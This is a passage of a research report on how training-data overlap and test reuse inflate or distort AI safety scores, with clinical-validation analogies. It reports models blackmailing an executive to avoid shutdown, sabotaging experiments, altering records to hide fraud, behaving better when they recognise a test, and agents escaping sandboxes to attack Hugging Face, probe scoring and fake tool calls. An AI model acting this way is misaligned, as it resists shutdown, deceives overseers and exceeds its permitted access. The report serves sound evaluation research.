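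| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 77.8% | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% | 78.9% | 18.9% | 13.8% |

On average, the models refused the original wording 0.9 points more often, but they also gave unsafe answers to it 1.3 points more often. Both rates can be higher because some answers are neither refusals nor practically useful to someone planning harm. An auditor would have to choose one measure in advance, since here the two point in opposite directions on safety. Neither difference suggests a large advantage for the public wording, but the planted leaks show that this may be weak evidence about exposure.

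Although these averages are small, the answers to many individual prompts changed. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the harmful prompts got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version. Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording to two of the models five times, and no answer changed from safe to unsafe, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. In a similar test with harmless prompts, 6% to 18% went from answered to refused.

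Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, also found models that answer a harmless request but refuse a close paraphrase of it. But they kept a paraphrase if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's, a loose test that may pass some pairs with different meanings. Human reviewers should therefore check the rewrites in a safety audit.

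The software that scores the answers can also create a form gap. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports the safety scores that LlamaGuard-3-8B gave to different wordings of the same refusal. The average scores were all above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, but for some prompts, rewording the refusal changed the score by more than 0.9. If a model words its refusals differently when the request is reworded, the scorer could create a gap even though the model refused both times.

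High refusal rates also cause a statistical problem. If a model fails on 3% of the prompts in each of three versions, at most 18 of 200 prompts can have a nonzero gap. That is below Opoku and Banahene's minimum of 30, so the auditor would have to use the interval with a half-width of 19 points. Reaching 30 would take at least 334 prompts, and more if the same prompts failed in several versions. Even with enough prompts, a transport radius of 2 points would be twice the failure rate of a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests.

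A memorised refusal would probably carry over to the rewrites, as the memorised answers did on ARC, because the same short refusal fits every version of a request. The gap would then be close to zero whether the model had learned to refuse only the test prompts or had become safer in general. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs new harmful requests that are as difficult as the old ones, not rewordings of them.

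## Claude and the blackmail test: training on close copies of an evaluation

Anthropic deliberately trained Claude on thousands of close copies of one of its safety tests, checked the effect with a different test, and published the results.

### The staged scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether AI agents would turn against the companies using them. In the best-known scenario, the model plays Alex, an agent that oversees a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. It learns from the emails that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day and replace it with a system that has different goals. Anthropic measured whether the model would threaten to expose the affair.

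The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed the only option. The chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. No model misbehaved when the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goals.

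These rates show how models behave in a test designed to provoke blackmail, not how often they blackmail people in real use, and Anthropic knew of no real cases. Anthropic also released the test's code and described the results in detail, so both could end up in the training data of later models.

### Training on close copies

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop this behaviour. The test averages results from three scenarios, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of the experiments reported here used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic pretrained before publishing the blackmail scenario. Its 22% starting rate of misbehaviour therefore does not reflect exposure to the published version.

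The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, each offering an unethical way to reach a goal. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had resisted the temptation. They then tried better answers, more data, and finally a very different kind of data:

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
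| Similar scenarios, ordinary good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the answers with ethical reasoning, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reason this way without them.

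Training on the 10,000 close copies removed only a third of the failures when the answers were ordinary, but most of them when the answers were better. The effect of exposure on a safety score therefore depends on what the copies teach as well as on how many the model sees.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, without tools or a chance to act. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting step, the model still misbehaved in 19% of runs.

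### The audit as a validation sample

Anthropic also runs an automated audit that covers many more situations. One AI model invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates the tools, while the model under test responds. A grader then scores the transcript for many kinds of bad behaviour, including deceiving users and helping terrorists.

Training on close copies of the three scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit. The model trained on advice did best overall, although its training data looked much less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the close copies. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

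The score after training on close copies is like apparent performance in clinical prediction, and the audit is like testing a risk score on outside patients. A developer who published only the 1% would make the model look much safer than it did in the audit. But the analogy is loose, and we cannot calculate the optimism by subtracting one score from the other.

One reason is that the scores have different units. The test gives the share of runs in which the model misbehaved, while the audit averages grades over all its scenarios, including many in which a given misbehaviour could hardly occur. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) warns that the absolute scores are generally not informative.

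The audit also samples a different population, whereas optimism here would concern performance on more scenarios like the blackmail test. The training scenarios resembled the test in structure but were newly generated, so 1% might be a fair estimate for further scenarios of that kind. The problem would then be transportability, as it was for the prompt-attack detectors on unfamiliar datasets.

Anthropic could separate the two effects by writing many families of scenarios and randomly choosing which to train on. The difference in scores between the families used in training and those left out would measure optimism. Any further drop in scores in very different situations would show how poorly the training transfers.

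The grader is another possible source of error, because it is also a language model. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to label whether another model had followed its instructions. In every case the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls when it was told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away, and in 3% when the prompt reversed the consequences. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts likely to provoke this, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary audits, but they show that a grader's own values can bias its labels.

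### Releasing the best of many versions

Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of the training data was one of the most important parts of their work. Even if the training data contains no test items, keeping the variant that scores best on a test leads to the winner's curse that SIREN is meant to correct.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each of which gives harmful answers to 10% of requests. The developer tests each version on 100 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. If the versions' test results are independent, the released version's measured failure rate will average 4.8%, less than half the true rate.

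With 1,000 prompts, the winner would average about 8.3%. A larger test therefore reduces this kind of optimism, but not optimism from overlap. This kind would also be smaller for successive checkpoints (saved versions from a single training run), because they tend to fail on the same prompts.

After Anthropic released Claude 4, a critic argued that the model's alignment assessment was open to this problem. Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many checkpoints and used the results to guide training. If a company keeps training until a model passes most of the tests, the model it releases will pass them even if it behaves well only in situations like the tested ones.

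Researchers who had worked on the assessment replied that they had not tried very hard to improve its results for that release. They had relied heavily on new attacks as well as a fixed set of tests, and had considered which evaluations had already influenced training. But they accepted that revising a model until the best available attacks fail eventually leads to a similar problem. They had also kept no evaluation untouched until the end. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, says that contamination and Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it) pose "little significant" risk.

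Automation could make test reuse more common. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had Claude autonomously train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and sycophancy. An automated researcher can try far more variants than a person can, and each comparison on the same benchmark is another chance to choose one that scored well by chance.

Searching for failures has the opposite bias. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but in a new scenario by Lynch and colleagues it interfered with an AI experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. In 8 of 20 runs of another scenario, it altered company records to hide evidence of possible fraud. So a perfect blackmail score does not rule out other misconduct. But the researchers had revised the scenarios until they found interesting failures, so the rates are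 not fair estimates for agents in general.

### The reusable holdout

Holding back one evaluation until the end works only once. If the model fails, the developer will presumably fix it and test it again, and the held-out items will then have influenced the model. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to reuse held-out data many times. Hardt (2015), a co-author, recommends a variant for benchmarks that companies use internally to test improvements before release.

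The developer can examine the training data freely but can query the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, the program calculates the average on both sets and answers according to the rule

answer = training average, if the two averages differ by less than *T* + noise

answer = held-out average + noise, otherwise.

Suppose the fixed threshold *T* is 4 percentage points and the noise is small. If a model refuses 92% of the training prompts and 90% of the held-out ones, the developer gets the answer 92% and learns only that the two scores are close. If it refuses 99% and 90%, the developer gets roughly 90%, which is the held-out score with a little noise added.

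The method comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics without revealing information about individuals. Changing any single held-out item barely changes the probability of any answer the developer might receive, so the developer can learn how well a model does overall but not enough about particular items to tune the model to them.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. The labels and all 10,000 predictors were random, so no rule could really do better than 50%. An analyst chose 500 predictors that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, combined them into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out cases. Its measured accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. When the data contained 20 weakly useful predictors, the analyst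 could still find a good classifier.

Cross-validating or bootstrapping the correlations alone would not have prevented this error, because the whole selection has to be repeated within each resample, as in the clinical models.

Thresholdout's protection eventually runs out. With *n* held-out cases, it can handle a number of overfitted queries roughly proportional to *n*², and far more queries on which the two sets agree. With ordinary reuse, the limit is proportional to *n*, according to *The Generic Holdout*. These results only describe how the limits grow, so a set of 100 prompts is not necessarily good for 10,000 tests.

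An evaluator could also reveal only whether a model passed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why this limit helps. Ten pass-or-fail answers have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so they can lead the developer to at most 1,024 different final models. The chance of a misleading final result is therefore at most 1,024 times what it would be for a model chosen in advance.

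To keep that chance below 5%, the evaluator needs a margin of error about twice as wide as usual. For a model that refuses 90% of 1,000 held-out prompts, the margin is about 3.9 points instead of 1.9. Giving the developer the exact refusal rate each time would reveal much more and require an even wider margin.

Neither method could have made the blackmail test reliable. Thresholdout's guarantee requires a large random sample of independent cases, and many variants of three scenarios are not such a sample. A set like AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts would be more suitable if its writers limited near-duplicates. Both methods also prevent only the overfitting that comes from repeated queries. If copies of the held-out items are already in the training data, the true average that the program protects is inflated.

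### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its three staged scenarios because the model often said it was being tested. The scenarios used for this model gave it opportunities for blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a passage of the system card reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the suite consisted of many similar variants of these scenarios, so it expected the model to have recognised the test even in runs where it did not say so.

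According to the card, this recognition "largely invalidated" the scenarios. Yet Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the training study, lists Haiku 4.5 as the first Claude model with a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 is also one of the two released models trained on close copies of the test, so its perfect score is very weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

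Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes how models behave. In the original blackmail experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. That is only a correlation, but Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes a later experiment in which researchers intervened directly, suppressing the activations in Sonnet 4.5 that represented a scenario as artificial. The model then mentioned being tested less and, in some cases, misbehaved more, though it was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Pan likewise argues that recognition seems to make Sonnet 4.5 look better in alignment tests.

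Let *r* be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Then

measured misbehaviour = *r* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose a model recognises a test in 80% of runs (*r* = 80%), and misbehaves in 1% of those runs and 10% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If an evaluator writes new scenarios that are just as recognisable, the rate on those will also be 2.8%, so the estimated optimism, which is the difference between the two rates, will be zero. But in real situations of the same kind, which the model does not mistake for tests, it would misbehave 10% of the time.

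A matched held-out set cannot reveal this error, because recognition affects both sets equally. Discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test helps only partly. If the model mentions the test in half the runs where it recognises one, regardless of how it then behaves, the remaining runs have a misbehaviour rate of 4%, still less than half the true rate. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, likewise notes that when 20% of runs show awareness, it is unclear how far to trust the other 80%.

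Training on close copies could teach a model to recognise a test, and both released models that Anthropic trained this way often did so. But models can also start to recognise tests without such training. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its o3 model increasingly mentioned alignment tests while training on other tasks. In alignment evaluations, which were not part of that training, the share of runs with such comments rose from 2% to 20.6%. In mid-2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more than previous models, although Anthropic had stopped training released models on the close copies by then.

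A fall in such comments isn't necessarily reassuring either. OpenAI tested o3 in a scenario that tempts the model to falsify records. Between a late stage of capability training and release, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched.

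Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. In the AI experiment scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it said it might be in a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. These samples are too small to show a difference between the two groups, but they are a reason not to add a fixed penalty whenever a model mentions testing.

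The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, which Anthropic did with a filter in its audit of Haiku 4.5. Without the filter, Haiku 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested more than seven times as often as Claude Opus 4.1. With the filter, it did so more than three times as often, and 9% of the transcripts still showed clear signs of awareness.

### Exposure that lowers measured safety

Material about a safety test often includes examples of models failing it, and articles about the blackmail test quote the threats. A model trained on these articles may learn that an AI in Alex's position is expected to blackmail Kyle. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 treated such prompts as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. In their research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a name other than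 Claude.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wrote 4,174 questions, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself, each with a safe and a harmful action to choose from. For 2,671 of the questions, they generated documents about AI systems in similar situations, which made up about 1% of the training data. They generated none for the other 1,503, which served as a held-out set.

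The models chose the harmful action at these rates before any post-training:

| Added documents | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI systems misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the harmful rate by 6 points on the matching questions and did not change it on the others. If the score is the share of safe choices, the optimism due to exposure is about minus 6 points, so a test made up of the matching questions would make the model look worse than new questions would.

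Training on documents about good behaviour lowered the harmful rate by 36 points on the matching questions and by 34 points on the held-out ones. Nearly all of the improvement carried over, leaving only about 2 points of optimism. An evaluator who knew only that 64% of the test had matching documents in the training data could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over.

The estimates come from one training run per condition, and the two groups of questions came from different sources, so small differences may not be reliable. The effect of the documents about misbehaviour also changed after all the models went through the same post-training. The model trained on these documents then chose harmful actions less often than the one without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But when they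 added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect could persist.

The insider-trading experiment by aithos may show negative optimism in released models. Like Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 did badly on the published prompt. It made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs, compared with almost none on much shorter or much longer versions. But it made the trade about as often on rewordings of similar length, which suggests that length and structure matter more than the exact text. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade in any version.

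An evaluator should therefore allow a correction to raise or lower the score. If a model refuses 90% of published prompts but would have refused 94% without exposure, then exposure has lowered its score by 4 points (an optimism of −4). Subtracting a standard 3-point allowance for contamination would lower the score to 87% and increase the error from 4 points to 7.

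## A disclosure form for overlap, and what reports disclose now

Readers can correct a safety score, or decide that it needs no correction, only if they know how the test data relate to the training data. Medical researchers have had a standard checklist for reporting this since 2015. In 2026, Angulo and colleagues published a form for AI scores and found that current reports contain very little of this information.

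### The medical checklists

The original TRIPOD guideline, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, treats internal validation, such as cross-validation or the bootstrap, as a necessary part of developing a model. It also strongly recommends external validation, which tests the model on other patients. These could be patients from a later period, another country or a different setting, or a different kind of patient, such as children if the original patients were adults.

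Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced that checklist with one that also covers machine learning. Their definition of test data rules out any overlap in participants with the training data. The new checklist has 27 items, and several of them concern optimism. Authors should:

- explain how they divided the data between building and testing the model
- describe every model-building step, including tuning, and the method of internal validation
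- identify differences between the two groups of patients, and compare the distributions of important predictors
- report performance with confidence intervals.

If authors do not know something on the list, they should say so. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study that tested a model only on patients from its training data could still comply by disclosing that.

TRIPOD also classifies studies by how the test patients relate to the patients used to build the model. *Validated Pretreatment Prediction Models for Response to Neoadjuvant Therapy*, a review of rectal cancer models, explains the classes:

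| Type | Test data | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The same data used to build the model | None |
| 1b | Resamples of those data | Internal |
| 2a | A random part of the same dataset | Internal |
| 2b | A non-random part, such as one hospital or a later period | Between internal and external |
| 3 | A separate dataset in the same study | External |
| 4 | New data for an existing model | External |

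A test of a language model can be classified using this table only if someone knows the model's training data. Young's study ran finished guard models on public prompts, so it looked like type 4. But if a guard had trained on some of those prompts, its result on them was type 1a, and Young had no way to tell. Medical readers can usually identify a study's type from its methods section, but evaluators of commercial models often can't identify the type of their own tests.

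### Judging the risk of bias

A score can be fully reported and still be untrustworthy. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives assessors 34 questions for judging medical prediction models, 16 on how researchers built the model and 18 on how they tested it. Assessors judge the two separately because the quality of a model does not determine whether its score is biased or accurate.

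Three of the questions about testing deal with optimism:

- Did the researchers avoid relying on apparent performance alone?
- If they split the data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage, meaning that no development data got into the test?
- If they used resampling, did they repeat all the model-building steps?

Assessors can answer "no information", and they rate the overall risk of bias as low, high or unclear. A single "no" does not force a high rating. For example, a model without external validation can still be rated low risk if the researchers built it on a large dataset and validated it internally. For a refusal rate on a public test, assessors would usually have to answer "no information" to the leakage question.

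Medical assessors have the same difficulty. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies it reviewed did not report safeguards against leakage. Under the new version, the ratings would mostly have reflected missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

Good reporting can also make a field look safer than it is. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. The reviewers relied on each study's description of its methods, so they could not rule out leakage that its authors had missed or left out.

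### Did the checklists change practice?

The most direct evidence comes from radiology. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 studies of language models, about half published before a TRIPOD checklist for such models appeared online in July 2024 and half after. The share of studies that gave the exact model version was 27% before and 29% after, and the share that gave the date the researchers used the model went from 37% to 34%. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant change was a fall in the share that published their full prompts, from 52% to 30%.

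This is weak evidence that the checklist does not work, because the review ended five months after the checklist appeared, and many of the later studies were probably finished before it was available. But the results do show that readers could learn little about overlap. About 40% of the studies used public test data, which a model could have trained on, and most of the 246 did not identify the model version precisely enough for a reader to look up when its training ended.

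Reviews of other fields also find gaps, although they do not compare reporting before and after a guideline. Across the 28 studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, average adherence to TRIPOD+AI was 60%. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* found that studies often gave incomplete information about their data. Adherence scores depend on the checklist as well as on how thoroughly authors report. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* warns that it judged conventional models by TRIPOD and machine-learning models by the longer TRIPOD+AI, which may account for some of the difference in their scores.

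### Dates in place of overlap

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) contains the medical research checklist that Suh and colleagues used as their dividing line. Researchers who follow it should report the sources of their training and test data, though they may answer "unknown". They should also give the dates of the oldest and newest text in each, and the last date of training. Their abstracts should say whether they held the test data out of training. The checklist doesn't include a measurement of overlap.

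Publication dates can at least set an upper limit on the overlap. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* calculated the share of its test articles published on or before each model's training cutoff. The share ranged from 5% for some older models to 40.2% for the most recent ones. To check for memorisation, the researchers then asked the eight models with the highest shares to complete abstracts.

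In the mixture formula, that share is an upper limit on *p*, the share of items the model has seen. If a model with a share of 40.2% did 10 points better on seen articles than on unseen ones, the optimism would be at most about 4 points. This limit assumes the stated cutoff is right and no article circulated earlier as a preprint. Angulo and colleagues note that cutoffs are self-reported and that later training can blur them.

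Dates are much less useful for an old public safety test. If every prompt was online before the cutoff, the upper limit on overlap is 100%, so the dates don't help the evaluator narrow the range.

### Five routes to the answer

Most classifications of contamination are meant for people who want to detect it. Angulo and colleagues instead ask which problems remain after an evaluator has applied a given remedy. They distinguish five types by what reaches the model:

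| Type | What reaches the model | Main remedies | A remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, exact or reworded | Keeping the test private; removing copies from training data | Searching only for exact copies |
| Derivative | The source material behind the item | Tracking sources; items that combine several sources | Keeping the test private |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Asking about things still unresolved at the cutoff | Tracking sources, which are older than the outcome |
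| Distributional | The general pattern of the items | Testing altered versions; generating new items | Writing items after the cutoff to an old template |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolating the test; checking what the model did | Any remedy applied to training data |

Contamination is direct if keeping the test private would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if not. A paraphrase of a test prompt counts as direct, because nobody could have paraphrased a prompt they had never seen. If an evaluator writes private prompts based on jailbreaks from a public forum, and a developer trains on the same forum posts, the contamination is derivative, because keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented it.

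Temporal contamination matters most for forecasting tests, where a model may remember what happened. It should rarely matter for refusals, because whether a model should refuse a request seldom depends on later events. Distributional contamination matters a great deal. Anthropic's training on close copies of its blackmail test is a clear example.

Angulo and colleagues say that distributional contamination changes what a score measures. In the blackmail test, for example, the problem may have been poor transportability rather than optimism.

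To report overlap as controlled on the form, evaluators must choose a set of alterations to the test in advance, such as new names or numbers, and report scores on the original and altered versions with uncertainty intervals. A small difference between the scores is only weak evidence that overlap had little effect, because exposure to the test data can raise both scores, as the planted leaks in *CleanScore* did.

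### Answers found during the test

An AI agent can find answers while taking a test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish three levels, according to the boundary the agent crosses. The answer may already be in the test environment, as when a coding task includes a version history containing the finished solution. The agent may find the benchmark and its answers on the web. Or it may break out of the environment meant to contain it.

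In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the independent investigation that Angulo and colleagues summarise, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared software cache, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents had already found a way to get the answers without breaking in. Within hours, they worked out how the benchmark generated the secret string that proves a task is complete, which OpenAI says was possible from the benchmark's published code. OpenAI first said the purpose of the attack was to get the test solutions, but the investigators found that it was mainly to understand how the scoring worked. Nobody has established whether any reported score was affected.

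Angulo and colleagues count finding the answer as contamination but treat tampering with the scoring as a separate problem, because the remedies differ. Isolating the agent helps keep it from finding answers, while a better-designed scorer helps stop it from getting credit for wrong ones. If a report says only that a model "cheated", readers can't tell which remedy the test needs.

For the first two levels, evaluators can look for evidence in the transcript, such as the web pages an agent opened. A transcript is less reliable if the agent has escaped, because the agent may have altered it. The investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained deliberately faked tool calls. Evaluators therefore also need outside monitoring, such as a record of network traffic that the agent cannot edit.

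This type of contamination happens during a single run of a test. The benchmark's makers can't rule it out, because another evaluator may give the agent web access. New test items don't always solve the problem. If the answers are in the environment, an agent can find them as easily for new items as for old ones, and the difference between its scores on the two sets will be zero.

### The four fields of the form

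For these reasons, Angulo and colleagues attach their form to a published score and not to the benchmark. It has four fields:

1. **Strata.** The evaluator gives the number of items, the score and an interval for each subgroup, such as each category of harm.
2. **Elicitation budget.** This describes how hard the evaluator tried to get the model to do the task, including the testing software and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them.
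3. **Contamination controls.** Each of the five types gets "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".
4. **Regeneration.** The evaluator says whether others can generate new items by a published procedure or have only the fixed set.

An entry of "unknown" should come with a reason. The information may be *unverifiable*, as when an outside evaluator cannot inspect the training data; *not assessed*, when the evaluator could have checked but did not; or *withheld*, when someone knows but will not say. Readers can then tell whether the evaluator lacked access or just did not check. If many outside evaluators write "unverifiable" for direct contamination, that also identifies a question only developers can answer.

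An evaluator can write "controlled" for acquired answers only if every relevant level is controlled. If an escape is possible, outside monitoring is also required. In the form's own worked example, the entry is "controlled" for a test with reviewed transcripts and no network access, but no outside monitoring. The entry should be "unknown", and the software that checks completed forms flags it.

### What 38 documents disclosed

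To find out what reports disclose now, Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read AI developers' system cards, papers introducing benchmarks, and reports by third-party evaluators. For each document, the coders chose the first capability score in the main text and recorded whether the document covered each part of the form fully, partly or not at all. The final rates cover 38 documents. The table gives the share with full information, followed in brackets by the share that mentioned the subject at all:

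| Subject | All 38 | System cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Third-party reports (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% (58%) | 0% (17%) | 63% (89%) | 43% (43%) |
| Elicitation budget | 13% (92%) | 0% (100%) | 21% (95%) | 14% (71%) |
| Direct | 5% (21%) | 0% (0%) | 11% (37%) | 0% (14%) |
| Derivative | 0% (11%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (21%) | 0% (0%) |
| Temporal | 8% (16%) | 0% (17%) | 16% (16%) | 0% (14%) |
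| Distributional | 8% (11%) | 0% (0%) | 16% (21%) | 0% (0%) |
| Acquired* | 5% (38%) | 0% (44%) | 0% (40%) | 14% (29%) |
| Regeneration | 11% (50%) | 0% (0%) | 21% (95%) | 0% (14%) |

*Only the 21 documents whose test gave the model some way to find answers outside its own parameters.

No document addressed all five types. Only two, both benchmark papers, fully addressed direct contamination, which is what most people mean by "contamination." The standard for "full" information was modest. A document could meet it by describing a search for copies or a properly held-out test set, without estimating how much overlap had changed the score.

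The coders looked at only one score per document and ignored checks on other benchmarks, so the zeros for system cards do not mean that developers never discuss contamination. A card would get a zero if it omitted overlap for its first test, even if it carefully analysed overlap for its tenth. The audit looked at capability scores, so it is only indirect evidence about safety scores.

The sample is also small. If the 38 documents were independent and randomly chosen, the 95% interval for the share with full disclosure of direct contamination would run from about 1.5% to 17%. But 19 of them came from seven organisations, which tend to reuse their own templates, so the documents are not fully independent.

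### How far the coders agreed

The coders often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its median over the eight subjects was 0.21, based on the 29 documents that both coders included after a practice round. Averaged over the subjects, observed agreement was 0.759, with partial credit for near misses, and chance agreement was 0.693. These averages give a score of (0.759 − 0.693) ÷ (1 − 0.693), or about 0.21.

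Chance agreement is high because most answers were "absent". On derivative contamination, for example, the coders agreed on 79% of the documents but had a kappa of zero. Hardly any of the documents discussed it in detail, so the low kappa is not evidence that the coders would disagree about one that did.

The disagreement about acquired answers is more serious. In 10 of the last 18 disputes, the coders could not agree on whether the subject applied to the test. An author of the study settled the disputes, and the reported rate of full disclosure was 5%, but settling them differently could have put it anywhere from 0% to 45%. The estimates for direct contamination are steadier, and filling in a form about one's own test should be easier than coding someone else's report. But nobody has tested how well evaluators complete the form or how well readers understand it.

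### A partial disclosure

Research papers often mention overlap without giving enough detail to correct for it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to resist jailbreaks. Their method first finds directions in a model's activations that represent harmfulness and refusal. It cut the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks by a factor of more than 4.6 on both main models.

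Chua and colleagues found the directions using a "held-out" set of 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat. This description usefully gives the prompts' source, number and purpose, but "held-out" alone could mean separate from the fine-tuning data, the test prompts or both. Separate sets can also contain near-duplicates of each other's prompts, so a full record would include how many there are.

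The original training of Llama and Qwen may have included AdvBench, and no statement about the fine-tuning data can cover that stage. The correct entry for it on the form would be "unknown (unverifiable)", however carefully Chua and colleagues separated their own data.

### Other forms for AI scores

Angulo and colleagues compare their form with three others. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, covers elicitation in more detail and calls for confidence intervals and the number of runs, but has no criterion for contamination. Evaluation Cards, published in 2026, also describe individual scores and cover strata well, but they have only one line for contamination, which the evaluator fills in before running the test, so it cannot record what an agent did during the run.

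The Contamination Transparency Card, also from 2026, covers overlap in more depth, distinguishing exact copies, reworded copies, copies with the same meaning, and tasks of the same kind. But it describes a benchmark at release, so it does not cover a particular model's exposure or a particular run.

An evaluator could combine these forms by using STREAM for the elicitation budget and adding the five contamination entries. OpenAI's 2026 guidance also overlaps with the elicitation field, since the company asks outside evaluators to disclose the system they tested, its tools, their elicitation methods and their validity checks.

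### A record for a refusal test

None of these forms requires the figures a clinical statistician would look for first: the score on data the model may have seen, the score on new data, and the difference between the two, with its uncertainty. A form could also include a field for how often developers used the test while building the model.

The record below adds these figures for an invented model, using the earlier example of a public test with 400 harmful prompts. The developer searched its training data and found exact or close copies of 120 of them.

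| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Strata | Ten categories of harm with 40 prompts each; scores and intervals attached |
| Elicitation | Public test software, version given; one attempt per prompt; no jailbreaks |
| Direct | Not controlled: 120 of 400 prompts in the training data |
| Derivative | Unknown (not assessed): some prompts adapt public jailbreaks |
| Temporal | Not applicable |
| Distributional | Unknown (not assessed): no altered versions tested |
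| Acquired | Not applicable: no tools, files or network access |
| Regeneration | Fixed set of prompts; no published procedure for making more |
| **Score on the public test** | 371 of 400 refused (92.75%) |
| Seen and unseen prompts | 119 of 120 refused (99.2%); 252 of 280 refused (90%) |
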